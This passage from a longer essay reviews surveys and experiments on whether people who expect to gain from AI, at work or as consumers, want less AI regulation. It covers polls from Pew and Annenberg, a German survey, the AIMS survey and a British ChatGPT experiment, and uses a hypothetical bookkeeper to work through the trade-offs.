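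AI use has spread quickly among US adults, but enthusiasm has not grown with it. Rutgers researchers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. In Pew's surveys, the share who felt more excited than concerned about AI in daily life was 18% in November 2021, 11% in August 2024 and 9% in June 2026. Frequent users may still hope for more from AI than other people do, if only because people who expect little from it have less reason to start. Using AI may also make people more positive, as it did in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, but other things, such as news of layoffs, may have offset this effect. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that 58% of voters already found their lives noticeably different because of AI, so people are also judging changes they did not choose.

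Nearly all of these figures are American, and other countries may differ. Germans in Brauner and colleagues' study expressed a similar, general concern about almost every scenario, while Americans in 2026 distinguished more sharply, at least between medical research and everything else. But Brauner and colleagues collected their data in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and their scenarios included machines destroying humanity, so the contrast may have little to do with differences between the two countries. People in China may expect more from AI than Americans or Europeans do, since Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no preference there for safety over innovation, but a choice between policies is only indirect evidence of what people expect.

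### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. McClain and colleagues put many of the same questions to 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences. Of these, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. A third of the public was unsure, compared with fewer than one in ten experts. The table shows how many in each group expected AI to have a positive impact in the United States over the next 20 years.

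| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The widest gap, at 50 points, is on how people do their jobs. In interviews with 30 of the experts, several praised the kind of gain Dana expects, in which AI takes over repetitive and mundane tasks. Experts also had more experience with chatbots. Nearly all (98%) had used one, and 61% of those users found it extremely or very helpful. Only a third of the public had used one, and a third of those users found it that helpful.

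Greater knowledge may explain part of the gap, but experts also have more to gain. Someone who publishes AI research can expect higher pay and better career prospects as the field grows, while most bookkeepers can't. The experts who answered were also mostly men, and male experts were more likely than female experts to expect a personal benefit (81% versus 64%), but the women were still far more hopeful than the public. On news and elections, though, experts expected almost as little good from AI as the public did.

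Experts and the public also seem to weigh benefits differently. In Brauner and colleagues' study, experts' overall judgement of a scenario was about three times as strongly related to expected benefits as to perceived risks. For the public, as Petrova explains, perceived risks counted for much more. If that holds generally, persuading the public to expect as much from AI as experts do would not make them equally enthusiastic, because they would still give more weight to the risks.

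The public and the experts barely differ on regulation. About six in ten members of the public worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and so did 56% of the experts. Experts were three times as likely to expect to benefit personally from AI, so if that expectation strongly reduced support for regulation, the gap should have been larger. The expectation may still reduce support, with experts' knowledge of AI's faults offsetting the effect.

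## Do people who expect to gain want less regulation?

Americans who expect AI to be good for their country are less likely than pessimists to want more regulation, but very few of them think there is already too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March 2026, asking what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

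| Expected impact on the US | Respondents | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Secondary reports differ on who the 43% refers to. In the original table, it applies only to the 84 people who expected a very positive impact. The question is also about the country, so it measures expected benefit to society rather than to the respondent.

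The 14-point gap between the mixed group and the most optimistic group is not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about 15 points because the most optimistic group is so small. If we combine the two positive groups, a little over 45% say "too little". The gap between them and the mixed group is between 11 and 12 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

The difference between the mixed group and the pessimists is larger and more certain. About 81% of the pessimists (the two negative groups combined) say "too little", 24 points more than in the mixed group, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Support for more regulation therefore seems to depend more on whether people expect AI to do harm than on whether they expect it to do good.

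Oddly, the most pessimistic group is also the most likely to say that the government has done too much (12%, compared with 4% of the most optimistic group), though the difference is barely statistically significant. Some of the pessimists who gave this answer may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI, and others may have misread the question.

### What if the public became more hopeful?

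If the 14-point gap were entirely causal, moving from the mixed group to the very positive group would make a person 14 points less likely to say "too little". If 20% of the public made that move, overall support for more regulation would then fall by 0.20 × 14, or 2.8 points, from 65% to about 62%.

That would be a very large shift in expectations. The mixed group is 32% of adults, so nearly two thirds of them would have to become very positive, and the very positive group would grow from 7% of the public to 27%. Given the margin of error on the gap, support for regulation could rise slightly, fall by nearly 6 points, or land anywhere in between.

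Under the same assumption, reassuring pessimists would have a larger effect. Moving 20% of the public from the negative groups to the mixed group would lower support by 0.20 × 24, or 4.8 points. If every American became very positive about AI, support for more regulation would fall from a majority to 43%.

### Questions about people's own lives

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, come closer to measuring expected personal benefit. In May 2021 they asked 3,524 US adults whether AI would benefit them personally and, separately, whether it would benefit society. About 45% expected a benefit in each case. They also asked whether people supported using AI, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it.

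The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates many links at once. The links ran from people's backgrounds and values to the benefits they saw in AI, and from all of these to their views on policy. People who saw more benefit, whether to themselves or to society, were much more supportive of using AI. Perceived benefit had a much weaker link to their views on management and regulation. The pattern was broadly the same for six specific uses of AI, including automating work, which respondents were told might make work less tedious but might also increase unemployment.

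Values predicted views on regulation better. The model included individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Without the links from these values, the model explained 8% of the variation in support for government regulation, down from 20%. The share it explained for support for using AI hardly changed, falling from 47% to 46%.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a course in AI, most of whom had worked in technical fields. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to themselves about one point higher than the public did, but their support for government regulation was practically the same. McClain and colleagues found a similar result three years later when they compared experts with the public.

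The 2021 survey was done before ChatGPT came out, when most people had little experience of AI to judge from. More Americans expected a personal benefit then than in any of the 2026 polls, although the questions differed. In Annenberg's second survey, from June and July 2026, people who used AI a lot, and so had probably gained something from it, were less likely to say the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 63% among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 70% among lighter users and 71% among non-users.

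The heavy users were also more likely than non-users to expect AI to be good for the country (29% against 9%). But only 6% of heavy users said the government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users. The main difference is that heavy users were more satisfied with the current amount of regulation. The gaps in the share saying "too little" are close to the margin of error, but heavy users were also the least likely to say this in the spring survey.

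### Does expecting an easier life matter?

In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for a German government survey. One question was whether AI would make everyday life easier, which is very close to what Dana hopes. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, which maps how answers to different questions depend on one another.

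In such a network, an arrow connects two questions when the answer to one helps predict the answer to the other, even after accounting for the other questions connected to it. Suppose that people who expect an easier life are less afraid of AI, and that people who are less afraid are happier with existing rules. If their expectations don't help us further predict their view of the rules once we know how afraid they are, the network has arrows from expectation to fear and from fear to the view of the rules, but no direct arrow from expectation to the view of the rules.

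A computer searches for a set of arrows that fits the answers well without adding needless arrows. Cremaschi and colleagues repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data and combined the results into one network. They could then fix the answer to one question and calculate the probability of each answer to the other questions.

| "AI will make everyday life easier" | AI is an opportunity | EU rules not strict enough | EU rules too strict |
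|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 15% | 39% | 10% |
| Somewhat disagree | 27% | 33% | 11% |
| Somewhat agree | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| Strongly agree | 68% | 26% | 13% |

People who hope AI will make their lives easier have a much better opinion of it than others do, and are somewhat less likely to want strict rules. They are barely more likely to think the European Union's rules, which were still a proposal at the time, are too strict. Most people who don't want stricter rules think the proposed ones are appropriate.

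The survey also asked whether there should be any legal requirements for AI, and 90% said yes. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough and still 73% among those who thought them too strict. Combining these percentages with the table gives an estimate of about 90% support among both people who strongly agree that AI will make life easier and people who strongly disagree.

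The study's own measure of influence, the Sobol index, supports the same conclusion. It is meant to show the share of the variation in one answer that another answer explains, and it is 0.0% for this link, compared with 32.9% for people's views of the EU's rules. The indexes are safer to read as a ranking than as literal shares, because the percentages in the previous paragraph imply that views of the EU's rules explain only about 4% of the variation in support for legal requirements.

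Support was also at 90%, which left little variation to explain. The yes-or-no question did not distinguish people who want a light labelling rule from people who want strict audits. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's regulation, so many probably judged its strictness from a general feeling about AI rather than knowledge of the proposal.

The network also cannot establish what causes what. The researchers ruled out some directions in advance, such as opinions about AI influencing age or voting intention. The computer chose others, but data from a single survey often fit an arrow equally well in either direction. In the published network, the arrow runs from seeing AI as an opportunity to expecting an easier life. If that is right, people's general attitude to AI shapes whether they expect it to make their lives easier, rather than the reverse, as the affect heuristic would predict.

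### Party, age and knowledge

In the United States, party is the most obvious alternative explanation for the link. In Annenberg's spring survey, 23% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, while 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate it. Republicans made up about 60% of the very positive group but only about 40% of the mixed group. By a rough estimate, differences in party makeup alone would account for 4 or 5 of the 14 points between those two groups, and only 2 or 3 of the 26 points between the mixed group and the most pessimistic one.

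The party gap depends on the question. "The government has done too little" is partly a judgement of whoever is in power, and in the same survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump. The parties are much closer when the question is about a specific rule. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2026), 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, compared with 63% of independents.

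Age does not explain the link in Annenberg's data, and may even hide part of it, because older people were more hopeful than younger people and at least as keen on regulation. In the spring, 21% of people aged 65 and over expected a positive impact, compared with 9% of those under 30, and 73% of the older group said that the government had done too little, compared with 70% of the younger group.

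An analysis that ignores income, occupation and other differences between people could also understate or miss any tendency for expected benefits to reduce support for regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people with higher incomes, in analytical jobs or in cities expected more personal benefit from AI and were also more likely to want careful management and government regulation. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit and wanted less regulation.

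Knowledge could have a similar effect. In the German survey, people who were more interested in AI were more likely to see it as an opportunity. Of those who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media, 92% wanted legal requirements, compared with 82% of those who had not. If well-informed people both expect more from AI and know more reasons to regulate it, expecting benefits would seem more compatible with supporting regulation than it is. However, knowledge is hard to measure in a survey, and interest and media use are only rough substitutes.

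### Could views on regulation shape expectations?

Confidence in the rules might make people optimistic about AI, rather than optimism making them content with the rules. Someone who thinks the government has AI under control has good reason to expect it to turn out well, which could explain why 53% of Annenberg's most optimistic respondents said the amount of regulation was about right. The German figures can be read the same way. Among people who thought the EU's rules were appropriate, 29% strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 60% of those who thought the rules were not strict enough.

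Following the same people over time would help. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents in both the spring and the summer of 2026, and their expectations for the country were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. An analyst could check whether people who had become more hopeful by the summer had also become less likely to want more regulation. This would not show which change came first, but experiments such as Haslberger and colleagues' avoid that problem.

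*Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,200 people each in Taiwan (January 2024) and the United States (April 2024). The surveys asked how much benefit and risk people saw in AI for the economy, the military and decision-making, and whether they wanted to regulate its use in election campaigns. A rule on campaign advertising would not delay economic or military benefits, so a wish to avoid delay cannot explain any link between seeing these benefits and opposing the rule.

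In the United States, however, each additional point of perceived benefit on a seven-point scale was associated with slightly lower support for regulating campaigns (0.12 points), after adjusting for perceived risk, party, education and gender. This suggests that at least some of the link between optimism and weaker support for regulation comes from a general attitude to technology or government, rather than from what people would lose under a rule.

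In Taiwan the link was equally strong but in the opposite direction, with each additional point of perceived benefit associated with 0.12 points more support. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that people who see great benefits in AI also see it as powerful, and so want to keep it out of politics. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs testing elsewhere. In both countries, perceived risk predicted support much more strongly than perceived benefit did. Each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.34 points more support in the United States and 0.50 points more in Taiwan.

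### Slowdowns and bans

Unlike these surveys, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023 asked about stopping AI development. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the answers of about 1,100 US adults to build two indexes, each from 1 to 7. One measures support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The other measures support for banning AI that is smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The average scores were 4.8 for slowdowns and 4.7 for bans, both above the neutral midpoint of 4.

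The survey measured trust in AI, not expected benefit. Respondents said how much they trusted chatbots, large language models (the systems behind chatbots), robots and game-playing AI. People who trust AI probably expect more from it, but someone can expect to benefit from AI without fully trusting it. For example, she might expect her software to save her five hours a week and still check every figure it produces.

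Bullock and colleagues found that, among people alike in age, politics, trust in government and several other respects, those who trusted AI more were less supportive of slowdowns and bans. Trust that was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers are spread around the average) went with support that was 0.37 standard deviations lower for slowdowns and 0.39 lower for bans. On the original scales, 1.6 points more trust went with about 0.6 points less support for either policy.

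When the researchers also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the links shrank by more than half, to 0.18 and 0.16. If trusting AI makes people see less danger in it, the larger figures are the better estimate of trust's full effect, because part of that effect works through perceived danger. If people trust AI because they already think it is safe, the smaller figures are better. The survey questioned people only once, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

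By contrast, people who trusted the government more and thought it could regulate AI were more supportive of both slowdowns and bans. Some optimists may therefore oppose restrictions because they doubt the government's competence, regardless of what they hope to gain from AI.

Even people who trusted AI a lot did not, on average, reject a slowdown or a ban. The correlations imply that someone one standard deviation above the average in trust would score about 4.1 on both indexes, which is close to neutral. That person would be much less supportive of either policy than the average American.

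### Opposing rules or wanting fewer of them

On regulation in general, optimists mostly want a smaller increase than pessimists do, and few want a reduction. Among Annenberg's two positive groups, people who said "too little" outnumbered those who said "too much" by at least five to one. "About the right amount" is harder to interpret. People who gave this answer might oppose any new rule, including Dana's audit bill, or might not know which rules exist. Roughly half of the optimists chose it, so optimists can't all be counted as supporters of new safety rules.

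Optimism about AI seems to affect support for slowdowns and bans more than support for legal requirements. Expecting AI to make life easier made almost no difference to whether Germans wanted legal requirements, but trust in AI made a clear difference to whether Americans wanted to slow or ban its development. This fits the earlier calculation, in which it took a much smaller expected gain to turn Dana against a ban than against an audit.

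But the two surveys differ in country, wording and what they measured, and the German question gave respondents much less room to disagree. The AIMS results also only partly fit the idea that people calculate what they stand to gain. If people opposed restrictions to avoid losing benefits, trust in AI should have reduced support for bans more than support for slowdowns, since a slowdown only postpones the gain. Trust was linked to lower support for both by almost the same amount, which fits the affect heuristic better.

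## What happens when AI helps or threatens people's own work?

Experiments can avoid the weaknesses of survey comparisons by changing what people know about AI and their own work. Haslberger and colleagues went further than most by letting people experience AI's help with work tasks. In July 2023, they randomly selected 504 of their 1,041 British participants, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts, and encouraged them to use the chatbot for three short work tasks. They told the other 537 not to use it.

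Participants first improved a rude, error-filled email about a workplace dispute. They then assessed how persuasive two texts were, one for and one against a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). Finally, they answered questions about a difficult passage from a practice law school admission test. To encourage effort, the top 10% of each group earned a bonus. The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT found it useful.

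### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The table shows how many people in each group then agreed with each statement, or thought each event likely in the next five years. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Statement or event | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change in points (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +8.8 (3.1 to 14.5) |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% | +7.5 (1.4 to 13.6) |
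| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19% | 16% | −2.7 (−7.4 to 2.0) |
| I will lose my job to someone better with technology | 9% | 9% | +0.2 (−3.3 to 3.7) |

(The text of the 2024 draft gives slightly lower figures than its tables: 5 to 8 points for the expected benefits and 7 to 10 for the threat and the limits.)

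These are large changes for a survey that took most people about 28 minutes. Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the changes may not have lasted. Using ChatGPT did little to increase people's worry about their own jobs. The ranges are consistent with a rise of at most 2 points in the fear of losing a job to technology and at most 4 points in the fear of losing it to a more skilled person.

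Support for government limits fell, but most ChatGPT users still wanted them. The question did not specify which forms of AI the government should limit, or how, so the answers don't show whether using ChatGPT would make Dana less keen on an audit of the most capable systems. Once a system passed, the audit would not limit how anyone used it.

The sample was unusual too. Two thirds were men and almost four fifths had a degree, reflecting who had ChatGPT accounts in 2023. But only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. Haslberger and colleagues think the effects would be larger among complete beginners, since even the comparison group had some idea of what ChatGPT could do. But people who have deliberately avoided AI might react less favourably than people who had chosen to open an account.

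### Did people want fewer limits because they expected to gain?

The share who expected people like themselves to benefit rose by 8.8 points, and the share who wanted limits fell by 8.3. The first change could explain the whole drop only if about 94 of every 100 people who came to expect a benefit because of the tasks also stopped wanting limits.

A reaction that strong is unlikely. In Annenberg's survey, the most optimistic Americans were only 14 points less likely than those with mixed expectations to say the government had done too little about AI. If expecting to benefit made British participants 14 points less likely to want limits, the rise in expectations would account for a drop of 0.088 × 14, or about 1.2 points. This calculation misses anyone who became more hopeful without moving from "disagree" to "agree", and the margins of error are wide, but most of the drop probably has another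 cause.

AI's apparent danger is a good candidate, since the share who saw it as a serious threat to humanity fell by 10 points. That drop would fit the affect heuristic if a pleasant experience with a helpful tool made the whole technology seem safer. Participants may also have learned about AI's limits. When Haslberger and colleagues asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs, ChatGPT users wrote slightly more about what AI could not yet do. Someone who has watched ChatGPT misread a passage may find it harder to imagine AI destroying humanity, whatever they expect to gain from it.

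The gap between users and non-users is much larger among American workers. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, non-users are 31 points more likely than users to say AI threatens jobs. EIG suggests that using AI may reduce fear of it, as exposure therapy does. The British experiment only partly supports this, because using AI made people less afraid that it threatens humanity but had no clear effect on their fears for their own jobs. Much of the American gap probably reflects who chooses to use AI rather than the effect of using it.

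### Support for retraining

Haslberger and colleagues also asked whether the government should be responsible for training everyone who wants to improve their skills, providing a job to everyone who wants one, and giving the unemployed a reasonable standard of living. None of these questions mentioned AI. Support for training averaged 4.13 on a five-point scale in the comparison group and was 0.21 points higher among ChatGPT users. Their support for guaranteed jobs was 0.14 points higher and their support for helping the unemployed 0.13 points higher, but neither difference was quite statistically significant. ChatGPT users also placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an eleven-point political scale, perhaps to be consistent with the answers they had just given about social policy.

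In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Haslberger and colleagues report stronger support only for "activating" social policy, such as retraining, which helps people adapt. They suggest that using AI "may activate" concern for workers it could harm. This sociotropic explanation fits the averages well, because people felt no more at risk themselves and expected to benefit, yet wanted the government to do more for others.

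The researchers did not predict this pattern. Before the experiment, they registered three predictions: that ChatGPT users would become more afraid for their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of social policy. Only the third was right. They added the sociotropic explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. They also did not ask participants how worried they were about other workers, so the concern for others is an inference.

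The averages also hide large differences between groups. This table shows how using ChatGPT changed the share of each group who feared losing their job to someone better with technology, and how it changed their support for two policies on the five-point scale.

| Group | Fear of losing job to someone more skilled | Support for the unemployed | Support for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +2.4 points | +0.28 | +0.28 |
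| Women | −6.0 points | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| No degree | +8.8 points | +0.30 | +0.19 |
| Degree | −2.8 points | +0.06 | +0.19 |

The whole retraining effect came from men. Haslberger and colleagues wonder whether this is because men have more recent experience of losing work to technology. The difference between men and women was only borderline significant on retraining, but it was clear on support for the unemployed, where the effects for men and women went in opposite directions.

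People seem to support unemployment benefits more as insurance for themselves than out of concern for others. Support rose among men and non-graduates, who became more fearful, and fell among women, who became less fearful. It barely changed among graduates, although their fear also fell. Graduates and non-graduates became equally keen on retraining, even though their fears moved in opposite directions. Concern for others (the sociotropic explanation) is therefore more convincing for retraining than for unemployment benefits. These results come from small groups, with 335 women and about 210 non-graduates, and the small increase in men's fear could easily be chance.

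Two other details of the experiment count against the sociotropic explanation. If ChatGPT had made people worry about other workers, they should have written more about job losses when asked what mattered most. Instead, job losses, which made up about a third of the answers, came up slightly less, by 1.3 points. Haslberger and colleagues think ChatGPT users may have been less worried that the government would need to intervene on a large scale, which is hard to reconcile with their greater support for retraining.

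In the second task, everyone read arguments about a basic income, but people who used ChatGPT probably also read its assessment of those arguments. Some of the change in their views on social policy could have come from that assessment rather than from what they learned about AI and work.

### Do other studies find the same?

Manschein (2023) ran a similar experiment for a master's thesis. Of 752 participants, 199 chatted freely with ChatGPT, 226 watched a video about it, and 327 did neither. Neither the chat nor the video changed support for redistribution. This is weak evidence against Haslberger and colleagues because their clearest result was about training, and a comparison with only 199 users would often miss an effect as small as the one they found for the unemployed. Chatting freely may also not have shown participants that AI could do their work.

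Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a conclusion closer to the insurance theory. In Western Europe, workers in occupations highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and job prospects. They are also less supportive of redistribution than others and more supportive of mainstream right-wing parties. Lall argues that expecting a higher income without much more risk reduces people's need for a welfare state.

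Both findings could be right. Redistribution takes money from people who do well, whereas training can help anyone, including an office worker who wants to stay ahead. Someone who expects to gain from AI might therefore want less redistribution and more training. Lall also compares people in different jobs, who differ in much more than their exposure to AI, while Haslberger and colleagues gave otherwise similar people different experiences. But half an hour of help with an email is a much weaker experience than years in an occupation that AI is making more productive, and Lall's workers have had more reason to work out where their interests lie.

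Timing may matter as well. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) explains that workplaces had hardly begun to use ChatGPT in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. Surveys already show signs of this. In the British comparison group, 19% thought technology was likely to replace their job within five years, while 41% of employed Americans in Annenberg's early 2026 survey worried about losing work to AI. The countries and questions differ, but a worker who tried the same three tasks today might well find them more threatening.

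### Telling workers that their jobs are at risk

Most experiments have told people what technology could take from them instead of letting them use it. The earlier ones were about automation in general. One of these, Gallego and colleagues' 2022 experiment in Spain, raised support for slowing technology down but not for compensation. In Zhang's studies, also about automation, even information about people's own jobs did not change their policy views.

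Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found larger effects by accounting for what people already believed. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%, and workers in food preparation put it at nearly half. The researchers then told a random part of the sample the average estimate among people in their own narrow occupation, taken from a 2020 survey. A figure of 45% would be bad news for a worker who had said 20% but good news for one who had said 70%.

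Workers who received bad news wanted higher income taxes, a larger basic income and more government-funded retraining than the comparison group. Those whose own estimate was at least 50 points below the figure they saw raised the average tax rate they preferred by 4 points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted. Few people can have received news that bad, so typical effects must have been smaller. Good news reduced support for retraining programmes but otherwise had little effect. This suggests that reassuring Dana about her job would change her politics less than frightening her would.

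The experiment also shows that simply comparing workers who fear losing their jobs with those who don't would have been misleading. In the comparison group, workers who saw no risk to their job wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of losing it wanted about 33%. That gap is more than 18 points, but very bad news changed the preferred rate by only 4 points. The effect may have been smaller partly because some workers didn't believe the figure they were given, but much of the gap probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers.

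Golin and Rauh's approach may help explain why Zhang found no effect. If some people in an experiment hear that their jobs are safer than they thought and others hear the opposite, their reactions can cancel out in the average. Arntz and Blesse found a similar pattern when they gave people scientific findings about automation and employment. The information reduced concern on average, but it shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.

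### Threats from AI in particular

Support for regulating AI seems to depend more on what people learn about AI than on how much they know. ChatGPT users in Britain wanted fewer limits after an experience that showed them its usefulness. In an experiment by Heinrich and Witko, news about AI threatening jobs raised support for regulation mainly among people who knew a lot about technology, which suggests that familiarity does not always make people more relaxed about AI.

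Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a large language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but did not affect support for classic redistribution. The videos presumably raised support for restrictions, because Battiston and colleagues treat them as a threat to people's own jobs.

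If so, the workers in Anelli and colleagues' study moved in the opposite direction to the British ChatGPT users, although both groups had seen a chatbot do office work. The British participants typed the requests themselves, for tasks that were only part of their work, and could take credit for the result. The other workers watched AI do the central task of their job without them. Dana might be delighted with software that drafts her emails but alarmed by a video of it closing the books at the end of the month.

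In an experiment, Battiston and colleagues gave participants political statements about AI and automation. The statements changed how many participants wanted politicians to intervene, but not how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs. This suggests that people can want government to act without feeling personally threatened.

### Why is relief from work hard to separate from losing it?

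Dana hopes the software will save her five hours a week, but her employer would then need her for five fewer hours. If the firm has eight bookkeepers and each saves five hours, the total is 40 hours a week, or one full-time job. Dana won't know until after the software arrives whether the firm will take on more clients, let everyone go home earlier or dismiss one of the eight.

Many workers want AI to take over some of their tasks even when they consider the risk to their work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers about their current tasks and prompted them to think about job loss and reduced enjoyment. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on average favoured automation by AI agents, often because it would free time for more valuable work. For the rest, they were neutral or opposed. A single question about "AI and your job" can't capture this variation, because a worker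 may want AI to do one part of a job and not another.

Losing tasks can be good or bad for a worker, depending on which tasks go. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations whose routine work computers could take over. Wages of accounting clerks rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Wages of inventory clerks, who check stock and keep records of it, fell by 13% while their number grew by 175%. When software takes the simple part of a job, what remains may require more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. When it takes the difficult part, more people can do the rest, and they earn less.

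An accounting clerk therefore gained from the technology if she kept her job but not if she lost it, though she might have been equally glad to stop copying figures in either case. Dana can't know from a forecast for her occupation which outcome she will face. Freund (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI using an economic model. He projects that workers with moderate exposure to AI will gain on average and those with high exposure will lose, but that outcomes will vary widely within the same occupation.

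This uncertainty makes experiments hard to interpret, because Dana has reason both to hope and to worry when she hears that AI will do half her data entry. If a researcher then asks whether she expects to benefit, her answer may combine the two. She could also move from hope to worry as she answers the questions.

Researchers can do better by keeping AI's abilities the same and varying only their consequences. *Labor as Capital* describes an experiment that does this for one possible consequence. All 1,039 participants, who were employed Americans, watched a video of AI performing workplace tasks, but only one group learned that employers can train AI on data from monitoring their staff. Since both groups saw what AI could do, any difference between them must come from that information. The same method could separate the effects of lighter workloads and job loss by telling one group that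 firms had used the hours AI saved to shorten the working day, and the other that firms had used them to cut staff.

### Fewer limits, more compensation

Haslberger and colleagues found less support for limits on AI and more for retraining. These results are compatible because a limit can take away a person's gain from AI, while retraining does not. Suppose Dana tries the bookkeeping software and finds that it would save her eight hours a week instead of five. Her expected benefit rises from 18 units to about 29. The audit bill would take away a tenth of that benefit, or about 2.9 units. The harm it would prevent to her and others is still worth only 2.5 units to her, so she now opposes the bill.

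A retraining programme for bookkeepers would cost her 1 unit in taxes, however much she gains from the software. Before she tried the software, she valued the help to other bookkeepers at 0.8 units, so she thought the programme was not worth the money. Now that she has seen how much of the work the software can do, she expects more of them to lose their jobs and values the help at 1.3 units. She now supports the programme, even though the same half-hour with the software has made her less willing to restrict AI.

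If the limit were a rule against replacing bookkeepers with software, her concern for colleagues would also count in its favour, and she would be torn. Retraining would let her help them and keep her eight hours. Demand for limits on AI among people who gain from it might therefore be lower in a country that already had generous retraining. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Threats can produce the opposite combination. If Dana expects to lose her job, she has good reason to prefer a rule that lets her keep working over a programme that replaces only half her income. Gallego's Spanish participants preferred such rules, and Anelli's workers presumably did too. Golin and Rauh's results partly fit this pattern. Workers who received bad news about their occupation were more likely to say they would join a union to protect their job, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change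 occupation. But they also wanted more redistribution, so people who feel threatened do not always choose protection over compensation.

On this account, a person's views could change quickly. As long as Dana thinks the software will help her, she opposes the limit and supports retraining for others. If her employer dismisses two of the eight bookkeepers, she may start to want the limit for her own sake. Expecting a gain from AI at work is a less stable basis for opposing regulation than, say, a general dislike of government.

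### A trial that measures hopes and policy views together

The June 2026 trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, by Nicolas Bottan and Marcel Preuss of Cornell University, gives people a clear reason to expect a gain at work, then measures their hopes for themselves, their expectations for other workers and their views on AI rules. None of the experiments above does all of this. The trial's registry entry contains no results yet.

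Bottan and Preuss planned to recruit 1,500 people and show each of them one of three short videos. One explains how technology can substitute for workers and reduce demand for their labour. Another explains how it can complement workers, making them more productive and raising their wages. The third, for comparison, covers an unrelated idea in economics. The study has separate indexes for personal expectations, labour market expectations, redistribution and regulation. Participants can also opt in to an offer to improve their skills, and whether they do so is better evidence of their intentions than a survey answer.

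With about 500 people per video, the trial could miss modest effects. If it measured support for regulation with a yes-or-no question and the complement video lowered support by 8.3 points, as using ChatGPT did, it would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the effect were half as large, the chance would be about one in four. The indexes may be more precise than a single question, but a video about economics is likely to change opinions less than using ChatGPT.

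The separate indexes for oneself and for the labour market would help most with the question that Haslberger and colleagues left open. Suppose the complement video makes people more hopeful about their own work and also raises support for redistribution. If it also makes them more pessimistic about other workers, concern for those workers is a plausible reason for the added support. If they become equally hopeful about everyone, this sociotropic explanation would be much weaker, because they would not expect AI to harm more workers than they did before.

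## How do people weigh lower prices, convenience and better health against AI's risks?

Even if the software never saves Dana her five hours a week, she can still gain from AI as a customer or a patient. If a phone company replaces some of its workers with AI, her next phone may cost less. Researchers have tested how people weigh gains like this against harms, but they have mostly asked whether a particular use of AI is fair or acceptable, and someone can welcome a use of AI without wanting fewer rules on frontier AI.

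### Cheaper products and lost jobs

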